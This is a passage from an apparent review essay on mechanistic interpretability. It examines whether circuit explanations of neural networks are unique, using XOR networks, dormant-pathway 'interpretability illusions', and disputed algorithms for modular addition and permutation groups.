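The circuit-first search tested every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output by deleting everything else and running what was left. A subnetwork that still got every answer right counted as a perfect circuit. The next step was to interpret each perfect circuit neuron by neuron, starting near the inputs. An interpretation assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a cut-off above which the neuron's activation means 1. It is valid if every neuron's value, read with its cut-off, matches its gate's output for the values of the neurons feeding into it.

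Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the network, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first search, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings across the two, including at least one for each. "Perfect" here means an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and "minimal" excludes mappings nested inside one another. Most of the interpretations and mappings were incompatible with one another.

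They repeated the search on many networks with different starting weights and layer widths. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks where the search found no explanation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because they skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

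The team trained networks with three-neuron layers to compute up to six gates at once from the same two inputs. They expected that computing more gates would leave a network less spare capacity for each one. The number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four. Beyond four, the change was not statistically significant.

Changes to the training helped less. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Some untrained networks computed a logic gate by chance, and these also had several explanations.

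Nobody can search a large network this way, so the team looked for a counterexample in a somewhat larger one. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 pixel inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons, and an output. They cut it at the first three-neuron layer, searched the small second part using the activations that real images produced at the cut, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part can continue into any of these, so the full classifier has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

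This shows that a circuit's location can be ambiguous in a network trained on images. But the search covered only circuits, not the algorithms they might run, and only a part of the network about as small as the XOR networks. So the result is weak evidence about what happens in wide layers or on hard tasks.

### How many of these are rivals?

The largest counts overstate the problem, as the detailed results for another XOR network show. It also had two layers of three neurons, and the team found 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations in it. They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs are 1" in half of them and "neither input is 1" in the other half.

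The cut-offs explain how both can be valid. The neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. An activation above a low cut-off means "not both", and one above a high cut-off means "neither". Both descriptions are coarse versions of a single quantity, the number of inputs that are 1, just as the OR was a coarse version of the sum in the two-neuron network. They are compatible, but they look like competitors because Méloux and colleagues allowed only variables with two values.

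The algorithm-first results for this network also contain some duplicates. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted the network, with 12 mappings in total. One formula is "at least one, and not both", and another is "it is not the case that both or neither". The second is the first with "yes" and "no" exchanged in both intermediate variables, and its mappings use the same neurons. The other two formulas, which work out the XOR and then check again that at least one input is 1, are related in the same way. If we treat each pair as one algorithm, two algorithms and six mappings remain, which is far fewer than the headline numbers but still more than one. In particular, "at least one input is 1" can be assigned to either of two neurons.

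So only some of the variety is a matter of grain or notation. The choice of grain is a problem in language models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent across inputs, but they contained largely the same MLP blocks even for unrelated tasks, so they explain little about any particular task. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but they also changed from one input to the next within a task, so a circuit found this way doesn't hold for the task in general.

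An obvious objection is that the networks are tiny. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Later studies have found similar problems in much larger models:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The search returned circuits with different structures that were interchangeable in function.
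- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took the group of neurons said to produce an answer and tested every subset of it, in pretrained models from three families. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and also got different circuits, but these were not interchangeable in function.

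Size alone therefore doesn't solve the problem. But the studies disagree about what the variety of circuits means. Interchangeable circuits may be partial views of one mechanism, as the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests, whereas circuits with different functions can't all be correct accounts of the same behaviour. Both findings may hold, because the studies changed different things.

Another reply is that researchers should prefer the simpler explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more node, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

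They largely agree with critics who say that the criteria are weak. A circuit passes their first test if it gives the right outputs with the rest of the network deleted, and the researcher doesn't have to explain why the deleted parts make no difference. They suggest stricter criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, which require a researcher to account for every low-level state and to give causal reasons for leaving a component out. Stricter criteria would probably remove many of the 85 circuits. The 159 mappings are harder for a realist to dismiss, because they had already passed every interchange intervention in the test.

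The searches show that certain criteria do not select one explanation of the XOR network, just as the warden's tallies do not determine the number of birds. To conclude that the network has no true algorithm, one would also need a reason to think that no further evidence could separate the candidates.

### Too little evidence and real redundancy

Several explanations can fit because the evidence is thin or because the network does the same job in more than one way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the first underspecification and the second overdetermination. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates overdetermination with a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either would have been enough to destroy the house, so asking which one was *the* cause is a bad question, even though the facts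 about the fire are definite.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes a network of this kind. Its input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit is the set of nodes that a researcher keeps while holding the others at zero. The last two columns show what happens when someone forces a node to 1 while the input is 0.

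| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Preferring small circuits rules out the third but gives no reason to choose between the first two, because exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. According to the circuit with $B$ alone, forcing $A$ to 1 should have no effect, but it does, and the circuit with $A$ alone fails in the same way for $B$. Only the circuit with both nodes is consistent with the interventions.

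If several explanations fit because the evidence is thin, a researcher can restrict which explanations are admissible, for instance by limiting their complexity. If they fit because the network is redundant, the researcher needs more kinds of intervention. Dropping awkward questions never narrows the choice, because any explanation that answers all the questions exactly also answers the remaining ones exactly.

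In this example we knew which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in some contexts, or only after someone disables the main one. Researchers have disabled components that mattered for a behaviour and seen other components compensate, which they call the hydra effect. No general method exists for finding the interventions that would separate such pathways. *Representation in large language models* argues that this is a practical difficulty rather than an objection in principle, since biologists cope with the same problem. For example, a beaver may build a dam both because it responds instinctively to running water and because it tends to copy other beavers.

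*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), examined when redundancy arises in small networks of varied design trained on logical tasks. Networks with wider hidden layers had many more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had found. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness, but task complexity was a strong predictor of it. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits grew. This may encourage realists, since it means a network can have many circuits and still have a single pathway. It also suggests that the simplest tasks, which researchers choose because they can check the answers, are a poor guide to how often circuits are unique elsewhere.

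### Dormant pathways

Interventions can also mislead, because they may make a network do something it never does in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input. Its three hidden neurons and its output are

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The number is carried by $h_3$. Nothing uses $h_1$, so it is *disconnected*. The output depends on $h_2$, but no input changes its value, so $h_2$ is *dormant*.

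With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Pasting $h_3$ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can instead swap along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the swap adds 4, split evenly between the two neurons. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, even though $h_3$, the neuron that carries the number, is unchanged. This works because the disconnected neuron $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, and the swap carries half of that difference into the dormant neuron $h_2$, which affects the output.

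Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model again had to finish a sentence about two people with the right name, as in the example of Juana, Kristi and the mango. An earlier study had concluded that one MLP layer contributes almost nothing to this task. The team used distributed alignment search to find a direction in that layer that seemed to record which name comes first. They then measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name a swap removed, with 100% meaning that no preference was left.

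Swapping along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while swapping the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. When the team took out the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. For comparison, they found a direction in the running total that passes between layers. Swapping along it removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average, and the swap still removed 127.5% without the disconnected part.

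Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to $h_3$ by itself, the direction that everyone regards as genuine in the copying network. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output, since raising $h_3$ by two and lowering $h_2$ by one changes nothing. When this part is removed, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test as well.

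They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring how much the model's preference between the names shrinks, because several components often contribute to the same task, and one that regularly removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the final answer.

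Another question is what "really" carries the number in the copying network. The function can be written as $x - x + x$, and Wu and colleagues say that the network can be seen as copying its input in two ways, both valid. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network. Rotating the axes used to describe the hidden layer gives the "illusory" direction the role of $h_3$. They argue that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP layer with other components, which seem to do different kinds of work. Their verdict therefore depends on treating the boundaries between components as natural, and they admit that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define.

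Much of the disagreement comes from different aims. The MLP direction is a bad answer to the question of which part of GPT-2 keeps track of the order of the names when it runs normally, but adjusting it is partly successful at making the model behave as if the order were reversed. Makelov and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss editing facts. A small change to one layer's weights can make a model give a new location for the Eiffel Tower, possibly through a dormant pathway. They don't count that against the edit, since an edit is meant to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

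Méloux and colleagues conclude that clarifying the aims resolves the debate, but this leaves open a factual question about what the layer does.

Makelov and colleagues could still find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A direction that can be found regardless of what the layer has learned can't be good evidence of what it has learned, whatever the researcher's aim.

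*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) returned to the dispute and compared learned swaps with swaps of the whole state at the same place. Swapping the whole state leaves a dormant part unchanged, so an effect that appears only with the learned direction is one that the network does not produce by itself. By this standard, even the effect of the direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated looks somewhat inflated, since swapping along it removed 140.7% of the preference, while swapping the whole running total removed 123.6%. The paper also points out that a learned swap can activate a dormant pathway without moving the activations further than a change of input would, so checking that an intervention is small doesn't rule the problem out.

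### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many explanations fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks share an explanation than to identify that explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (main ICLR conference), Sun and Toneva (2026) call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare families of implementations because individual circuits and explanations don't correspond one to one.

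Their test compares two networks. It first alters parts of one network that don't matter for the task, producing variants that should share the original's explanation. It then checks whether the original's activations are closer to a variant's or to the other network's. Activations are closer when a linear map converts one set into the other more accurately. If the variant is closer every time, the score, called congruity, is 0. If each is closer half the time, the two networks can't be told apart and the score is 1.

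Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. Each transformer decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity. Transformers with different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with those that used counting. So the score also reflected that two ways of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting.

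They then turned to the task with the two names, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

The method still requires choices. Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found to know which parts of the language models they could safely alter, and those circuits may not be unique. They also argue that equivalence makes sense only at a chosen level of abstraction. If the explanation is the entire network, no other network implements it, but if it specifies only the right output for each input, every network that solves the task does. The test can show that two networks are equivalent at a given level, but not which level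 is right.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the narrower problem that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It offers guarantees of stability against such changes. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only one. In the network with two copies, a method that always reported $A$ alone would be perfectly stable and would still miss $B$.

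### The best case for each position

Realists can point out that a network may have a true algorithm even when the evidence fails to identify it. In the network with two copies, better questions narrowed three candidates to one, which was correct. Sun and Toneva's test distinguished sorting from counting with no prior information about which was which. Researchers can also intervene on a network as often as they like, which few other sciences allow, so they have more hope than most scientists of finding a question that decides between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* grants that its argument doesn't refute realism, but asks realists to show that their evidence singles out the algorithm they claim to have found. Few have done so, and the 159 mappings show that passing every interchange intervention isn't enough.

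Pluralism is most convincing when the descriptions are compatible. A neuron whose activation depends on how many inputs are 1 distinguishes "both" from "not both" and also "neither" from "at least one", so it would be a mistake to insist that only one of these descriptions is true. Méloux and colleagues mention a more ambitious example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions. But explanations that contradict each other about what an intervention would do can't both be true. "Only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" are both false of the network with two copies, however well each one predicts its ordinary behaviour.

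For a pragmatist, an explanation has to support prediction or control, and several may do so equally well. Wu and colleagues take this approach to IIA. The higher the score, the more confidently a researcher can use the simple algorithm to reason about the network under the interventions tested. Researchers can meet this standard now without settling what an algorithm "really" is. It also explains why the same direction in GPT-2 can be acceptable for one purpose and misleading for another.

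But people usually apply an explanation to cases beyond those used to test it. Two explanations that tie on every test so far can give opposite predictions about the next input, so a pragmatist who cares about that input has to choose between them, just as a realist does. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers what happens when someone files an explanation with a regulator. Two analysts who each made defensible choices could file circuits that do different things, and the regulator couldn't tell from either document that the other explanation was possible.

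## Small networks whose algorithms were worked out and then disputed

Networks that only do modular addition or combine permutations are small enough that size can't explain disagreements about how they work, as it could for a language model. They usually have a single layer of neurons, researchers can run them on every possible input, and mathematicians have long understood both tasks. If researchers can find a network's true algorithm anywhere, they should be able to find it here. But for each task, a team published an algorithm with strong evidence, and others who studied very similar networks then disagreed with it.

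### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it quite suddenly learned those too. This delayed jump is called grokking.

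According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns numbers into rotations. It picks a frequency $k$, sets $w = 2\pi k/113$, and stores each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. It then adds the two angles with the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

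On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each step is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, the point (−0.50, −0.87), and 7 is at 210°, the point (−0.87, −0.50). The identities give $0.43 - 0.43 = 0$ for the cosine of the sum and $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$ for the sine. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is position 3. The answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason the network uses several circles at once. If we add a second circle with steps of 150°, the correct answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

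Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence:

- The numbers that the network assigns to its inputs had noticeable strength at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those.
- Ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly everything the output layer reads. Along these directions the activations matched $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained.
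- A simple formula in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in each of 433 neurons, out of 512.
- Ablating any of the five frequencies in the output scores greatly increased the error. Ablating everything else reduced it by 70%.

Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network proves nothing by itself. Finding only five or six of the 56 possible frequencies is much harder to attribute to the researcher's method. The team also used the five frequencies to track training. The mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. Performance on new pairs jumped after that, while the network was losing what it had memorised.

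### A second procedure with the same answers

Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply two inputs, which attention can do because it scales one quantity by another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when attention can't do this. They trained an ordinary transformer to add modulo 59, and another whose attention they had fixed so that it weights all positions equally. They named the procedure described by Nanda and colleagues the clock, and concluded that the ordinary transformer used it. They concluded that the other transformer used a different procedure, which they named the pizza.

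The pizza starts with the same circle but takes the average of the two points. For 8 and 7, the average is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies on a line through the centre at 45°. The averages for all other pairs that sum to 3 lie on this line too. Every answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The network then has to double the angle of the line, which it can do approximately with absolute values:

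$$\alpha = \tfrac12\,|\cos wa + \cos wb| - \tfrac12\,|\sin wa + \sin wb|.$$

The same calculation with the axes rotated by 45° gives a second number, $\beta$. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For 8 and 7, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.97$, which again indicates position 3.

Both procedures point the right way, but the strength of the pizza's signal depends on how far apart the inputs are. These three pairs all sum to 3 modulo 12:

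| Inputs | Steps apart | Strength with the clock | Strength with the pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

When two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, the average of their points is at the centre and the signal vanishes. On a clock face, for example, the points for 1 and 7 have the same average as those for 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. With an odd number of points, such as 59, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but some come close, and using several circles compensates for this.

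Accuracy can't distinguish the two procedures, since both networks were always right. Zhong and colleagues instead measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs that are the same distance apart, relative to how much it varies overall. A value near 0 means distance determines the score. This ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When the team kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, a formula with the pizza's distance factor explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

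They also nudged the stored position of each input and recorded the effect on the scores. The pizza algorithm uses the inputs only through their sum, so nudging either one should have the same effect. The two effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

So the first account was wrong as a general description of how networks learn this task, although at this point it still seemed right for the kind of network Nanda and colleagues had studied. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched quite sharply between the clock and pizza procedures. Some seemed to use the clock procedure on some circles and the pizza procedure on others. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged their inputs in circles by the team's strict measure. With two to four layers, the figure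 was between 6% and 12%. The team left the non-circular networks for later study.

Neither account fully explained how the ReLU neurons produce their combined output, either. Nanda and colleagues had shown only what that output looks like. Zhong and colleagues had described the step by running through every input, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this gives a description no shorter than the thing it describes. That paper explains the step as numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many narrow strips. Each neuron computes the height of the same curve at a different angle, and the weighted total approximates an area that equals the required cosine.

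### Was there ever a clock?

Papers from 2025 challenge the view that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that both are versions of a procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and only one number is in both sets. Addition modulo a prime such as 59 has no such exact sets, but a neuron with a given frequency still responds to answers that sit close together on its own circle, and several circles together leave only one answer.

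This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, with 59 possible answers, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by a tenth of its own score. With 3,481 possible answers (59 squared), seven are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew this slowly. When the team trained networks to add modulo 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that pick out exact sets of remainders. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% in networks without attention, though transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

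If this is right, the clock and the pizza are like two implementations of one sorting method, and both earlier accounts can be true at a more detailed level. But the shared description has little detail. It covers the step where the network combines several circles to narrow down the answer, and leaves out how the network gets from two inputs to a position on each circle, which is where the clock and the pizza differ.

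In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and examined the numbers going into the neurons for each circle. In a clock, attention has already added the angles at this stage, so every pair with the same sum should be at the same point on the rim. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, as expected for a pizza. Neurons in the supposed clock also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which was supposed to indicate a pizza.

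They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs excited each neuron most. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 apart on a standard measure of distance, and both were about 0.1 from the distribution for a network that adds its inputs. A fourth design, which receives the two inputs side by side, kept both angles separate and so produced a doughnut-shaped surface (a torus), while the others produced a disc. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all four designs as one family.

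The disagreement is partly factual and partly about how finely to describe the algorithm. The factual question is whether particular activations show that the ordinary transformer has added the angles before they reach its neurons. The disc is good evidence that it hasn't, so the clock account looks false on this point, at least for the network that served as its main example. Nanda and colleagues' claims about later stages still hold, because a pizza also produces $\cos w(a+b)$ by the time the signal leaves the neurons. The difference between 0.17 and 0.85 also remains. The two networks do produce different patterns of scores, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that makes their algorithms different.

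The newer view has not replaced the older ones. In November 2026 the survey by Barez and colleagues still presented trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers had recovered. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), from the same month, applied Zhong and colleagues' distance measure to networks trained under several learning rules and found values between 0.976 and 0.990, well inside the clock's range. But those networks have separate weights for each input, like the design that produced a torus. A torus network's output scores also don't depend on the distance between the inputs, so a high value on the measure rules out a pizza but doesn't show that the network uses a clock.

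Other recent work supports the part of the explanation that all sides accept. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features combined by trigonometric identities in a model that does modular arithmetic with images. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies, and says that each neuron's random starting weights determine which of the competing frequencies it learns. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) is more cautious. It points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can do the task, and that earlier theory assumed waves from the start, so it tries to derive them from the training data.

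### Two accounts of shuffling

Adding hours on a clock is one example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The ways of rearranging five objects form another, with 120 members. A network can be given two of these rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and the order within each pair matters.

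Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that covers every finite group. It uses *representations*, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c = ab$, because $c^{-1}$ then undoes $ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

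Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in their main network's output scores. They could read the entries of $\rho(ab)$ out of the neurons, and removing those entries for the more important representation destroyed the network's performance. Networks trained on seven groups all seemed to use the method, though which representations they used varied between training runs.

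Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same set-up but found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They instead explain the network using *cosets*, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5".

One neuron can test for this set. Places 1 to 5 have the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The neuron takes the value of the place from which the second rearrangement fills place 5 and subtracts the value of the place to which the first moves object 1. If the first moves object 1 to place 4 and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 5, the result is $2 - 2 = 0$ and the neuron does not fire. If the second instead leaves place 5 alone, the result is $4 - 2 = 2$ and the neuron fires. This shows that object 1 does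 not end up in place 5, so the output layer lowers the score of every answer that puts it there. ReLU turns negative results into 0, so other neurons have to cover the cases this one misses. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the answer.

The output scores couldn't distinguish between these accounts. In the most common representation in these networks, which has four-by-four matrices, the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ is the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, minus one. The number left in place equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. A network that counts shared cosets therefore gives the same ranking as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace. The entries of $\rho(ab)$ in the neurons don't distinguish the accounts either, because a network could hold them after finding $ab$ in some other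 way.

Stander and colleagues found patterns that the matrix multiplication account doesn't predict. Almost all of the neurons' inputs took a few distinct values that matched cosets. Neurons tied to the same coset also had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 81%, while those tied to different but closely related cosets showed almost no correlation. To test their own account, the team reversed the sign of both inputs to the neurons, and accuracy stayed at 100%, as expected. Reversing only one input reduced accuracy to zero.

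Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had noticed something true about individual neurons but missed how the neurons work together. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended distributed alignment search.) The network does use the four-by-four matrices, but it uses them to rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, the equivalent of the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron measures where the corners end up along one direction.

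This explains the five values in the coset account, which are the positions of the five corners along that direction. All 25 neurons in a well-formed circuit use the same direction. The coset account allowed any values that cancel at the right moments, including many that would give wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned one representation far more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs only five points and 25 neurons, compared with ten points and 100 neurons for the other.

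The coset account was therefore incomplete. The representation account was right about which matrices matter, but it treated the neurons as a black box and attributed to them a multiplication that nobody could later confirm. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as the originals. The tests were worth running because an explanation could have failed them, but passing them was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

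### Using an explanation to prove something

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method is based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program must be correct even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can only weaken the guarantee. An explanation is better if the guarantee is closer to the true accuracy and the proof is shorter, which in practice means the program needs less computation.

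For permutations, the program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the correct answer's score is above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 5 and the difference can't exceed 3, the real network must be right on that input. If the difference could be 6, the program counts the network's answer as wrong, even though it may well be right.

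Gross and colleagues first tried this on a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their 151 small transformers do it by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Using more of this explanation made the proof shorter, but the guarantee got worse:

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
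| Treat the network's three pathways separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tighter estimates | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The first row gives a perfect guarantee but requires no understanding. The guarantee therefore means little unless we also know how much work the proof takes, and there is no agreed rate for trading one against the other. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the pair of numbers as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The last two rows show that the result also depends on how skilfully someone turns the explanation into a proof.

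Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average across 100 networks for rearranging five objects. A proof based on the five-corner explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% every time. Chughtai and colleagues' account gave no useful guarantee either, because it doesn't describe what the neurons do.

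Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which the five-corner explanation scored zero. In many of them, the neurons did not share a single direction, or some of the 25 pairs of corners were missing. The explanation really was wrong for those networks, even though they all had the features that the two earlier teams had reported, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the error.

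A zero doesn't always mean the explanation is false. The coset account is partly right and still scored zero, because the program had to use the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified. Small errors cause a similar problem. In the largest-of-four networks, Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simpler one that was nearly the same. The true combined error was small, but without an explanation of why the errors don't build up, the proof had to allow for the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger and made the guarantee useless. This problem is likely to get worse in networks with many layers.

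Even a short proof with a strong guarantee establishes only that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, not that it runs the algorithm in the explanation. The proof supports the explanation indirectly, because it has to exploit some real regularity in the weights, and the explanation pointed to that regularity. But a second explanation could describe the same regularity in different terms or exploit a different one, so compact proofs don't solve the problem of identifiability.

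### What each side can take from these cases

Two teams disagreed about how the permutation networks work, and a third found structure that both had missed. The third team's account explains why each of the others saw what it did. It also explains which representations are common, which neither earlier team could do. This is close to what a realist would hope for, and there would be no reason to expect it if explanations were only a matter of taste. The circles in modular addition have also held up, and every team since 2023 that has looked for them in networks of this kind has found them.

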